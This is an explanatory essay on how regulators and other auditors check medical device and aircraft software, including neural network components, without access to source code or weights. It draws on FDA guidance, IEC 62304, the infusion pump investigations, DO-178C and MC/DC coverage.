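# Auditing learned AI components in medical and aviation systems without source code or weights

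## What is being audited, and to whom it is closed

Medical devices and aircraft run on software, and in most cases a public authority must approve a device before a company may sell it, or an aircraft before it may carry passengers. Those authorities mostly judge evidence of what the developer set out to build, which hazards it considered, what it tested and how the tests came out. They seldom read the program itself, which generally stays with the company that wrote it.

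A participant in *Final Guidance* (2023), a public webinar held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asked how literally to take a phrase about tracing test cases to source code. Justin Post, a policy analyst at the agency, answered, "We're looking at documentation. We're not looking at source code." He was speaking only of premarket review, the FDA's examination of a medical device before it goes on sale, and he added that reviewers can ask for more if they start to see problems in the paperwork.

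Aviation authorities have easier access to the code. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells applicants to submit some software development records and make the rest available on request. The agency's older instructions to its staff, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), made sampling the primary means of checking. A reviewer picked a representative set of records and might, for example, trace one requirement through the design and source code to the test results. The FAA replaced that order with a new *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018). The 2017 circular does not specify how often FAA engineers examine source files.

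The developer reads and tests its own code and keeps records of this work, and the regulator looks for gaps in the records. This division of labour works as long as the records connect each requirement to the code. That connection is harder to make when part of the software learned its behaviour from data.

### Code, firmware and the parts of a learned component

Source code is the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The manufacturer loads this machine code into the device, where it is called firmware. Compiling normally removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, so someone who copies the firmware out of a device gets the instructions without much of the explanation.

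A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour came from training on data. It has no line of source code that states a rule such as "sound an alarm when the patient's blood pressure drops below 65 millimetres of mercury". When a programmer writes that alarm, the code includes a line that compares the pressure with 65, and a reviewer can find the line, the requirement that called for it and the test that exercises both.

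Two invented examples help to show what it contains instead. Neither product exists, and the numbers are made up too.

The network in the intensive care unit's bedside monitor takes the last 20 seconds of a patient's arterial pressure, at 100 readings a second, and turns those 2,000 numbers into one score between 0 and 1. When the score passes 0.8, the monitor warns the nurse that the patient's blood pressure is likely to fall dangerously low within ten minutes. The monitor's manufacturer bought the network from a supplier.

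The landing aid is a camera-based system for a small aircraft. For each image, its network estimates the aircraft's distance to the runway threshold, height above the runway, and offset to the left or right of the centreline. The equipment maker trained the network itself, for daylight approaches in clear weather to paved and marked runways. These stated conditions are the network's operating domain.

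Either network comes apart into five pieces, and an auditor may get hold of some without the others.

| Part | What it is | In the bedside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The layout of the calculation: how many layers, and what feeds into what | 2,000 readings in, several layers, one score out |
| Weights | The numbers, fixed by training, that the calculation uses | Some hundreds of thousands of numbers in a file |
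| Training data | The examples that shaped the weights | Pressure recordings from past patients, each marked with whether the pressure then fell |
| Training code | The program and settings that adjust the weights | Software on the supplier's computers, absent from the monitor |
| Runtime program | Ordinary software that feeds inputs through the network on the device | Part of the monitor's firmware |

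The calculation itself is elementary. A layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the monitor's first layer has 64 units and each unit takes all 2,000 pressure values as input, that layer has 64 × 2,000 = 128,000 weights, plus 64 offsets. Training starts from more or less random values. The training code runs a batch of recordings through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, and then the supplier freezes the weights. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and no requirement corresponds to any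 one of them.

An auditor cannot always infer one part of the system from another. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, since the result also depends on the structure, the training settings and the starting weights. Two networks with an identical structure, which they call the "skeleton", can also behave very differently. An auditor who has seen the supplier's patient recordings and found them excellent still does not know how the monitor's network behaves. Cen and Alur argue that the auditor needs some access to the trained model to find out, if only to try inputs on it. They add that an auditor can learn nothing about the developer's process and reasoning from the trained model alone.

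Before a trained model runs in a physical device, engineers often round its weights to fewer digits so that it fits a small processor. The runtime program may also do the sums in a different order from the training software. The installed model, meaning the version that runs in the device, can therefore differ slightly from the model the supplier tested.

### Audit, verification, validation and certification

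People use these four words loosely, often for one another, and the differences matter a good deal once an auditor has only partial access.

Verification means checking that the developer built the system as specified. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) defines it as confirmation, by objective evidence, that the output of a development phase meets the requirements that went into that phase. Testing is one way to do this. Inspecting source code is another, and the FDA lists it as a verification activity. So someone should be reading a medical device's code, and that is normally the developer.

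Validation means checking that software is right for its use. The FDA defines it as confirming that the specification conforms to user needs and the intended use, and that the software can consistently fulfil its requirements. This calls for testing the software in its real environment or a simulation of it.

A product can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification of the bedside monitor requires a warning at least two minutes ahead in 90% of dangerous falls, and the monitor achieves 93% in tests on patient recordings. It passes verification on that requirement. But if a nurse on a busy night needs five minutes to reach the bed and start treatment, the monitor fails validation, and studying the weights would not reveal this. The landing aid would have the same problem if its specification assumed fresh runway paint and its customers flew to airfields with worn markings.

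Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or by a body that the law empowers, that a product meets the applicable requirements. The product is usually more than the software. The FAA issues type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, and treats software as one aspect of them, so the landing aid's network would not have a type certificate of its own. Medical device regulators use different terms (the FDA "clears" or "approves" a device, depending on the route), but they also make the decision about the device and its intended use.

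Cen and Alur define an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance, and they include audits that a company conducts on itself. Self-examination is useful, but outsiders learn from it only what the company chooses to tell them. The term is more useful if it is reserved for an examination, by someone other than the developer, of whether a system meets stated requirements. Such an audit may cover verification, validation or both, and it need not end in a certificate. For example, a researcher can audit a monitor by testing it against its published specification and reporting the failures.

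### Closed to whom

Software is "closed" relative to a particular person, so the same network can be closed to one party and open to another.

Software in both industries is usually closed to the public. Patients and passengers can read a manual, perhaps a summary of the approval, and little else. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most commercially valuable thing a company might disclose. They also cite privacy, because training data may describe real people, and security, because an attacker can exploit a system whose workings are known.

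An independent researcher is better placed than the public to audit the bedside monitor. She can buy one second-hand, feed it artificial pressure signals and record when it gives a warning. This is query access, which lets her only choose inputs and see outputs. She might also extract the firmware. The landing aid would be harder to test because she would need the equipment, realistic images and a way to present them to the camera. As Cen and Alur note, such researchers sometimes work without telling the company, and then they get no cooperation and very little access.

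Regulators can often request access to a system's internals but don't. The FDA does not ask for source code in an ordinary premarket review, though it reserves the right to request additional information. The FAA can request any data it needs to confirm that an applicant has met the objectives. For devices that use machine learning, the FDA's 2023 guidance lists questions about the developer's methods and frameworks, the populations the data came from, how, when and where the developer collected the data, and what it did about bias. The list does not include a request for the weights.

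Finally, a component can be closed to the manufacturer of the product that contains it. The FDA uses the term "off-the-shelf software" for a generally available component over which the device manufacturer "cannot claim complete software life cycle control", and gives operating systems and display libraries as examples. A network sold to many device makers seems to fit this definition. The definition fits a network built for one customer less well, though that customer could know just as little about how it works.

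The maker of the bedside monitor may have received the network from its supplier as a compiled library, with no training data, training code or readable weights. If the FDA wants to know which patients the recordings came from, the manufacturer has to ask the supplier, and the contract determines whether it gets an answer. Yet the FDA holds the company that submits the device responsible for considering the device's risks comprehensively. This may be the most awkward form of closure, because the company responsible for the component cannot examine it. Aviation has had to deal with suppliers too, and the FAA's 2003 order allowed a software review to take place at the premises of the applicant's supplier.

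### Who audits, and what they can claim

Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if it does not. Regulators are clearly third parties, as are journalists and academics working independently. Two kinds of auditor that matter for medical devices and aircraft are harder to classify this way.

Notified bodies are organisations that EU countries designate to assess products before sale. Cen and Alur class them as third parties in their account of the EU's AI Act. But a medical device manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, so by their definition the body seems closer to an external auditor, though one with public duties.

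The FAA delegates much of its work to designated engineering representatives, private engineers whom it authorises to examine technical data and find that the data comply with the rules. The 2003 order was addressed to them as well as to FAA staff. Some are consultants, and others work for the company whose designs they examine. A company employee may have better access to the landing aid's code, weights and training images than anyone at the agency, but is less independent.

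Hospitals seldom think of themselves as auditors, but unlike the others, they have their own patients. Without access to the weights, a hospital can run the bedside monitor for three months with the warnings silenced, then compare the warnings with what happened to each patient's blood pressure. The result would bear directly on validation, at least for that hospital and its mix of patients.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. The hospital can support the claim "The monitor missed 7 of 100 dangerous falls in our unit" with query access and good records. Checking "The supplier trained the network on patients like ours" requires the training data, or trustworthy documents about them. The landing aid's maker might want to claim that the estimated distance from the centreline is wrong by no more than two metres for every image in some precisely defined set. No finite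 number of test flights alone can establish that, and a mathematical proof would require the weights. The claim that the network in this particular monitor is the one the regulator assessed is about the installed model, which the hospital and the monitor's manufacturer may both be unable to inspect.

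## How medical device software is checked without reading its code

Even without its neural network, the bedside monitor runs ordinary software, including a hand-written alarm that sounds when the patient's arterial pressure drops below 65 millimetres of mercury. The FDA uses a set of documents, listed in its 2023 guidance on device software, to decide whether the monitor may be sold. The guidance is not binding, and a company may offer other evidence that satisfies the law, but it is the best available description of what reviewers expect.

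### What the company sends

How much documentation a company sends the FDA depends on how badly its software could hurt someone. The FDA asks for Enhanced Documentation if a failure or flaw could create a "hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury" to the patient, the user or anyone nearby. Otherwise, Basic Documentation is enough. The company chooses the level and explains why, but it must judge the risk as if the device had no protections. For example, the maker of a drug pump cannot choose Basic on the grounds that an alarm would interrupt an overdose.

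In the FDA's examples, a forehead thermometer and a blood pressure monitor with an inflatable cuff need only Basic Documentation. A hospital ventilator needs Enhanced Documentation because badly timed breaths could kill (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance*). A pressure sensor that surgeons implant in the pulmonary artery needs only Basic, although it is in the FDA's highest risk class, because the danger comes from the implant and the surgery, and none of the software is inside the body. The bedside monitor probably needs Enhanced, since intensive care nurses rely on its alarm to tell them when a patient is deteriorating.

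The FDA lists ten items. One is the statement of the level and the reasons for it, and these are the other nine.

| Document | At the Basic level | Added at the Enhanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Software description | Functions, inputs, outputs, platforms, any off-the-shelf software | Nothing |
| Risk management file | Plan, assessment and final report | Nothing |
| Requirements specification | What the software must do, with its ranges and limits | Nothing |
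| Architecture diagrams | Modules, the connections between them, the flow of data | Nothing |
| Design specification | Nothing (the company keeps it on file) | The specification itself |
| Development and maintenance practices | A summary, or a declaration of conformity to parts of the standard IEC 62304 | Complete configuration and maintenance plans, or a somewhat broader declaration |
| Test records | A summary of all testing, with the full procedure and report for the whole system | Procedures and reports for single units and for their integration |
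| Version history | Each tested version and what changed | Nothing |
| Unresolved anomalies | Known defects left in the product, with reasons | Nothing |

The risk management file links the others. Suppose the monitor's maker lists the hazard "pressure falls and nobody notices". It estimates the severity of the harm and the level of risk, then compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it should have written down beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds a control. The FDA prefers a change to the design, then a protective measure such as an alarm, and only then a warning label or training.

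Here the control is the alarm, and the company numbers every link in the chain. Hazard 12 leads to requirement 40, which is that the alarm must sound within five seconds of the pressure dropping below 65. Requirement 40 leads to an item in the design specification, and then to tests of the alarm routine alone, the routine together with the pressure sensor's software, and the complete monitor. The numbers are made up, but the FDA describes the same kind of chain. A reviewer can follow it from the hazard to the test results. The company also has to consider whether the control creates a new hazard, such as nurses learning to silence an alarm that sounds all night.

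Reviewers can learn from some of the other documents how the company works as well as what it built. The FDA expects the design specification to be written before the code and to be detailed enough that programmers make few decisions of their own. If a company writes its design records long after the work, the agency may doubt that the company controlled the design. The list of unresolved anomalies describes each known defect, how the company found it, its root cause if known, and why the company considers it acceptable to leave unfixed.

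The version history shows which software the company tested, which matters for learned components too. Aneesh Deoras, who leads a team of FDA device reviewers, said at the FDA webinar that reviewers often have to ask what software a device was running when the company tested it two years earlier. The last entry in the history should describe any difference between the tested version and the one on sale, and assess whether that difference affects safety.

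### Where the source code stays

The FDA does not ask for source code among the ten items, leaving the company to inspect the code and link it to the design. Until 2023 the agency also asked for a separate traceability analysis. Justin Post said in the webinar that companies should still keep this analysis in their own files, and that reviewers would judge it from the links visible elsewhere in the submission. He said that, at a minimum, reviewers want to see a test for each requirement.

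The FDA can check for itself that the tests match the requirements, but it relies on the company for the link between the requirements and the code.

How much protection that gives depends on which values the tester tries. Suppose the programmer typed 56 instead of 65 as the alarm threshold. If a tester feeds the monitor a simulated pressure of 60, no alarm sounds, the test fails and the company finds the error. If the tester tries only 50, the alarm sounds, the test passes and every link in the file looks correct. A careful FDA reviewer could still notice, without seeing the code, that nobody had tried a value just under 65, but she would need the detailed test procedure. For tests of single routines, the company sends that procedure only at the Enhanced level.

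The FDA's guidance does not list what should prompt reviewers to request more information, and it does not rule out requests for source code. But reviewers mostly ask for more when the paperwork looks wrong, so they have little reason to ask when a submission looks in order.

### Components the manufacturer cannot see into

The FDA does not tell companies how to develop software. Many follow IEC 62304, a standard for the life cycle of medical device software that the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It sets out the tasks a manufacturer must carry out, from planning and requirements through coding and testing to release and maintenance, and makes them stricter for software that could cause more harm. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B software could contribute to a minor injury, and class C software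 could contribute to death or serious injury.

A company can declare conformity to parts of the standard instead of describing its development practices to the FDA. The declaration replaces only that description, so the company must still submit the risk file and test reports. Deoras said that for this part of the submission, classes A and B largely match the FDA's Basic level and class C the Enhanced level, but he advised companies to determine the FDA level independently. One reason is that under the standard, a manufacturer can count protections outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off, before choosing a class, whereas the FDA wants the risk assessed without them.

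The standard also has rules for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). This means generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, such as an operating system, or previously developed software without adequate records of its development. These rules are the nearest precedent in conventional practice for a closed component, because they cover software that the manufacturer uses but did not write and may never be able to read.

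Suppose the monitor's maker buys a compiled library that smooths the pressure signal. For software in classes B and C, the maker must first specify what the library has to do. For example, it might require that for any pressure between 0 and 300 millimetres of mercury, the library return a smoothed value within 1 millimetre of mercury of the correct one, within 50 milliseconds. The maker must also specify the hardware and other software the library needs. It then tests the library inside the monitor against those requirements.

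The manufacturer also has to assume that the library might fail. If a wrong value could hide a dangerous fall, the manufacturer treats that as a possible cause of harm and looks for a control, perhaps a short routine of its own that compares the smoothed signal with the raw one. It must at least check any list of known defects that the supplier publishes for the version in use. It records the library's name, maker and exact version, and plans how to handle patches, upgrades and the product's discontinuation. It does not have to obtain the library's source code for any of these steps.

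That is a sensible way to handle a closed component, and much of it would work for the network that predicts falls in pressure. The manufacturer can record the network's version and test the network in the monitor, and the ordinary alarm at 65 will still sound if the network misses a fall.

The network is harder to test than the smoothing library. Smoothing follows a formula, so an engineer can calculate the right answer for any signal she invents. Whether a warning was right depends on what happened to a patient, so the manufacturer needs enough recordings from a sufficient variety of real patients. The supplier's defect list is also less useful for the network. A programmer who finds a faulty line in the smoothing library can describe when it produces errors, but if the network misses falls in patients with irregular heartbeats, someone has to notice the pattern before the supplier can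 list it.

A network that the supplier develops specifically for this monitor may not count as SOUP. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has to control the supplier's work through their contract and its own quality system.

### Visits to the manufacturer

Inspectors can still examine documents that stay with the company. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and bases US requirements on ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers. FDA investigators visit manufacturers and sample their records, including design files, complaints, corrective actions and dealings with suppliers. They can take a requirement from the monitor's submission and ask the engineers to show how they designed, built and tested the device to meet it.

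The new rule also ended an exemption that let companies withhold internal audit reports, supplier audit reports and management reviews from routine FDA inspection. If the monitor's maker has audited its network supplier, an FDA investigator can now ask to read the report. That report could be one of the better sources on a component the manufacturer itself cannot examine, provided the manufacturer asked the supplier good questions.

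In an inspection, investigators mainly check whether the company has adequate procedures and follows them. They have only a few days to cover a whole factory, so the visit is not a code review. For most moderate-risk devices, the FDA does not inspect before clearing the product.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the same notified body usually audits the manufacturer's quality system and assesses the technical documentation for its devices. That documentation must describe how the company designed and developed the software and include evidence of its validation, typically with summary test results. The law requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, and many use IEC 62304 to show that they have.

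How thoroughly a notified body assesses a device depends on the device's risk class. It examines the documentation for every device in class III, the highest class, but for many devices in the middle classes it examines only a representative sample. A vital-signs monitor whose failure could put a patient in immediate danger falls into class IIb, so the assessors might study a related product in detail instead. They can demand further tests or evidence if they find the documentation unconvincing. After certification they return at least once a year, and they make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Source code is not on the regulation's list of standard documents, so the European review uses much the same kind of evidence as the American one.

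### When the FDA analysed the code

Problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body at a set rate, led the FDA to go further. Between 2005 and 2009 the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, according to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious category. The number of deaths is less certain. FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010) put it at more than 500 over five years, while Stobbe's *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps* (2010) put it at more than 700. A report linking a pump to a death does not establish that the pump caused it, and user error caused some of the adverse events.

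The FDA nevertheless concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering, and that they occurred across manufacturers and types of pump. Some pumps failed to sound alarms, and others sounded them for no reason. The agency admitted that dealing with failures case by case had not been adequate.

In April 2010, the FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers* offered a voluntary static analysis, which examines code without running it, of the software in any new or changed pump. The FDA's laboratory already had some experience with this from investigating devices that had failed in hospitals. An article by the FDA's Raoul Jetley and Paul Anderson of GrammaTech, a company that sells analysis software, described when such investigations happen, and GrammaTech reprinted part of it in *FDA’s Use of CodeSonar® Detailed in Embedded Systems Design*. A manufacturer normally investigates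 its own failures, but the FDA may step in if it doubts the manufacturer's findings or remedy. Its investigators then have to examine code they have never seen, which is very slow to read by hand.

An analysis tool does some of that reading. Suppose a pump's program reserves space in memory for eight digits, but a loop writes nine under some rare combination of settings. The ninth digit overwrites whatever is stored next in memory, which might be the infusion rate. Engineers call this a buffer overflow. A test finds it only if the tester happens to try those settings. The tool instead gives each variable a symbol in place of a number and works through the possible paths in the program, tracking what values the symbols could have. If it finds a path on which the loop can write a ninth digit, it reports the line of code and the conditions that lead to the error.

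Anderson gave the results of one FDA investigation in Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects*. The device's software had 200,000 lines of code, and its manufacturer knew of 118 bugs from complaints. The static analysis tool found 82 of them, about 70%, and another 45 errors that nobody had reported.

Anderson, who reported these numbers, was a vice-president of the company whose tool the FDA used. He described the device only as a widely deployed commercial one, so it may not have been a pump. He did not report how many of the 45 errors could have hurt a patient, or how many false alarms the investigators had to sort through. The tool also missed 36 known bugs. Even so, the 45 errors were in a product already on the market, after whatever testing and review the manufacturer had done, and finding them this way required access to the source code.

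On a web page about pump software, the FDA acknowledged two limits of the normal way of checking device software: assessing the development process gives "only indirect insight" into the quality of the resulting software, and system-level tests can comprehensively cover only the simplest systems. Yet the agency did not make code analysis a routine part of review. *CDRH Software Forensics Lab*, an article in the trade newsletter *The Gray Sheet*, had reported that the FDA hoped manufacturers would pay for such analysis and catch faults before sale.

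The pump programme then led mostly to better documentation and more inspection. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, investigators visited all 20 registered pump manufacturers in a campaign that began in November 2011, and the agency warned that it might inspect a factory before clearing a new pump. The FDA (2014) also recommended that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case, a structured argument that the design and its protections make the pump safe enough. In a pilot with 30 submissions, the agency saw more clearances and fewer withdrawals. Its review time hardly changed, though manufacturers took longer to answer its questions.

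Static analysis would help with only part of the monitor that contains a neural network. It could find a buffer overflow in the runtime program that feeds pressure readings to the network, but it could not detect a badly trained weight, because a bad weight is still a valid number.

### A hazard nobody thought of

These checks assume that someone has thought of the hazard. The FDA asks for "known or foreseeable hazards", and a company can answer in good faith and still leave one out.

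One of the pump faults, known as key bounce, makes a useful test. When someone presses a mechanical key, the contacts can close, spring apart and close again within a few thousandths of a second. If the software doesn't ignore the repeats, the pump may read one press as two. The FDA described a pump that occasionally turned a single zero into a double zero. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011), a report on what computing researchers had learned about device safety, linked key bounce to patients injured or killed by overdoses after software read 20 millilitres as 200.

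Suppose a pump's maker had listed "nurse enters the wrong dose" as a hazard but had not thought of a bouncing key. The maker would have written no requirement to ignore repeated contacts, so the design would not mention them and no test would look for them. Every hazard in the file would still lead to a requirement, and every requirement to a test that passed. The FDA reviewer would see a complete file. An inspector would find that the company had followed its procedures, and a European assessor reading the same documents would also miss the hazard.

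An experienced engineer reading the source code of the keypad routine might well have noticed that it lacked a delay. An automatic tool probably would not have, unless someone had configured it to check that one press produces one digit. Unlike a buffer overflow, which is an error in almost any program, registering two zeros is an error only if the nurse pressed the key once. Fu made the related point that IEC 62304 governs how a company develops software but does not supply the requirements, where many flaws begin.

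Testing might have caught the fault. If the key bounced once in 5,000 presses, a trial with 1,000 presses would have missed it about four times in five.

The better protections against missed hazards come from outside the manufacturer's own list, and one is a hazard list written by someone else. For example, FDA researchers and their academic partners published a sample hazard analysis for a generic pain-relief pump, which companies could adapt for their own products. A reviewer with such a list can ask why a hazard is missing from the manufacturer's file. This helps less with a new kind of device, which has no predecessors to learn from.

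A second approach is to write requirements about the outcome. Fu's example was "stop delivery if dose exceeds patient's prescription". A pump that obeyed this rule would stop a tenfold overdose whether it came from a bouncing key, a nurse's mistake or a cause nobody has thought of yet. The pump would need to get the prescription from a source other than the keypad, and the rule does not protect a patient who receives too little.

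## How aircraft software is checked through its development records

Aircraft makers also begin with hazards, and the severity of the worst one determines how much evidence the developer must produce for each piece of software. The standard for that evidence is DO-178C. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with its rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives it the same status in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

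### From severity to software level

Safety engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which covers large passenger aircraft, sorts the effects into five classes and sets a probability limit for four of them. The class also determines the software level. The last column gives the number of DO-178C objectives at each level, as counted by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aviation software.

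| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
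| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

The landing aid could fall into more than one class, depending on its use. If it only advises a pilot who can see the runway, a wrong reading might count as major. If it steers an autopilot through fog, the same reading could kill everyone on board, and the same code would have to meet the objectives for level A. (The FAA has easier targets for the smallest aircraft, but the reasoning is the same.)

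The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure of one in a billion is calculated. The goal is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the goal equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

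These limits apply to failures of the system. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks, and if two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. They do not make such estimates for software, which doesn't wear out; a faulty line gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid the idea of a failure probability for software. Severity determines both the system's numerical target and the software's level, but no formula converts one into the other. Suppliers' tables, including Rapita's, often print the probabilities next to the levels, which can wrongly suggest that level A software has been shown to fail less than once in a billion hours.

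Like the FDA, the FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so the developer works through the objectives for the software's level instead. One objective is that the finished program complies with its requirements. Developers may propose their own ways of meeting an objective. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of the work. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 verification objectives among the 71.

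### From requirement to machine code

Suppose the landing aid also warns of a bad approach. The network estimates the aircraft's position, and a few lines of conventional, hand-written code decide whether to sound the warning. At level A, those lines are part of a chain like this one.

1. The system requirement is that the landing aid must warn the pilot of an unsafe approach close to the ground.
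2. The high-level requirement is that the software must sound the warning within half a second if the aircraft is below 200 feet and is either more than 15 metres off the centreline or descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute.
3. The low-level requirement names the routine, the values it reads, the order of its steps and how often it runs. A programmer should be able to write the code from it without asking any more questions.
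4. The source code contains the comparison itself.
5. The compiler turns the source code into machine code for the landing aid's processor.
6. Testers write tests from the requirements, run the machine code and record the results, with at least some of the tests on the same kind of computer that will fly.

Traceability is the set of documented links along this chain, in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links forward to check that nobody forgot the half-second limit, or backward from any line of code to find the requirement it serves. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code serving no requirement counts as a finding against the developer, even if it works. Such code might be left over from another product, and nobody has considered what it could do in this one.

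Some software requirements don't come from a higher-level requirement. For example, a programmer might decide to ignore any height reading that differs from the previous one by more than 50 feet, because the sensor sometimes produces spikes. This is sensible, but it could delay a warning. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developer must pass it back to the safety engineers so they can look for new hazards.

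In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. At level D, the argument is mainly that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the machine code satisfies the high-level requirements. Low-level requirements and source code enter the argument only at level C and above. So aviation already approves some software mainly by testing the finished program against its requirements, but only where a failure would have minor effects.

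### Structural coverage

Testers can write a test for every requirement and still have some code that the tests never run. They find that code by measuring structural coverage, which means running the tests they wrote from the requirements while a tool records which code runs. If some code never runs, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

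Coverage requirements get stricter from level D to level A. Level D has no coverage objective. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The landing aid's warning has three conditions, which can combine in eight ways.

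| Row | Below 200 feet | Off the centreline | Descending too fast | Warning | Needed for MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | ✓ |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | ✓ |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No | ✓ |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No | ✓ |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | No | |
| 8 | No | No | No | No | |

Rows 2 and 6 differ only in height, and the warning changes, so height matters on its own. Rows 2 and 4 show the same for the distance from the centreline, and rows 3 and 4 show it for the rate of descent. The four tests in rows 2, 3, 4 and 6 are therefore enough, and four is the minimum for three conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but could need as few as 11 tests.

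Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or", so that the warning sounds only if the aircraft is low, off the centreline and descending too fast. Row 1 runs every statement, and rows 1 and 8 together make the decision come out both true and false, which is enough for level B. Both tests pass despite the mistake. Row 2 exposes it, because the aircraft is low and off the centreline but the warning doesn't sound.

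At level A the developer also has to look at the machine code. If the compiler has added instructions that do not correspond directly to the source, someone must verify that they are correct.

Even full MC/DC would not reveal that 200 feet is too low for a useful warning, or that the requirement needed a fourth condition. It would also show little about the landing aid's network, because one image can run nearly all of the code that does the network's arithmetic without testing whether the weights are good.

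### Who looks at the records

The FAA's 2003 order described four reviews, which the industry calls stages of involvement. The first covers the plans, before much development has been done. The second usually comes when at least half of the design and code exists, and the third when at least half of the verification is complete. The last comes when the software is ready for approval. An early review is useful because fixing a bad plan takes much less work than redoing two years of testing.

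Reviewers sample the records at each stage. In the third review, for example, they might take the test for row 2, check that the expected result follows from the requirement, and ask to see the log. If they find problems, they can take a larger sample.

The developer sends the authority three main documents: the plan for certification, an index that identifies the exact version of the software, and a final summary of what the developer did and which problems remain. The developer keeps the rest. For levels A to C, the source code is part of the type design, the official definition of the approved product, but that does not oblige the developer to hand over a copy. At level D, the source code is not part of the type design. The FAA can choose to stay out of this process for a particular project, and the developer then meets the objectives for dealing with the authority just by producing the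 documents.

The reviewer is often not an FAA employee. The FAA designates individual engineers to make findings on its behalf, and it can also authorise a whole company to do so under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, introduced in 2005. The company chooses the people for the unit that does this work. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 people in its unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

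Delegating makes sense because the FAA could not hire enough specialists to examine every part of every aircraft, and a Boeing engineer with 20 years of experience in flight controls may well spot an error that a visitor would miss. But the FAA may learn only what she and her colleagues decide to pass on.

### Older and bought-in software

Much aircraft software is older than the project that uses it. A company can reuse software that the FAA has already approved, but it must first review the software's service history and fix any safety problems. It must also check that the level the software was developed to is high enough for the new use. For example, software developed to level 2 of the 1985 standard can serve at levels B, C and D, but not at A. If the company changes the software, it analyses what the change could affect and repeats the relevant verification.

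Software that never went through DO-178C is harder to approve. Engineers can reverse engineer it by recreating the missing requirements and design documents from the code, then writing tests against them. This normally requires the source code, so a company that has bought only a compiled library needs its supplier's help. If the code is faulty, engineers may also write the fault into the requirements, and every link and test will then be consistent with it. Someone therefore has to decide independently what the software should do.

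The other option is service history, the argument that software has already run long enough without serious trouble, which may replace part of the missing evidence. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study by the avionics company Thales for the FAA, describes how a developer could make this case. The developer has to show that the old and new uses are similar, including the range of the inputs and how often they arrive. It also needs records of past failures detailed enough to establish their causes, and a statistical model that fits those failures.

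Few developers manage to use service history as evidence for assurance. Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through their decision procedure ended in discarding it. They proposed a simpler alternative that assesses the whole system and bases the minimum period of service on the level of assurance the developer wants to claim.

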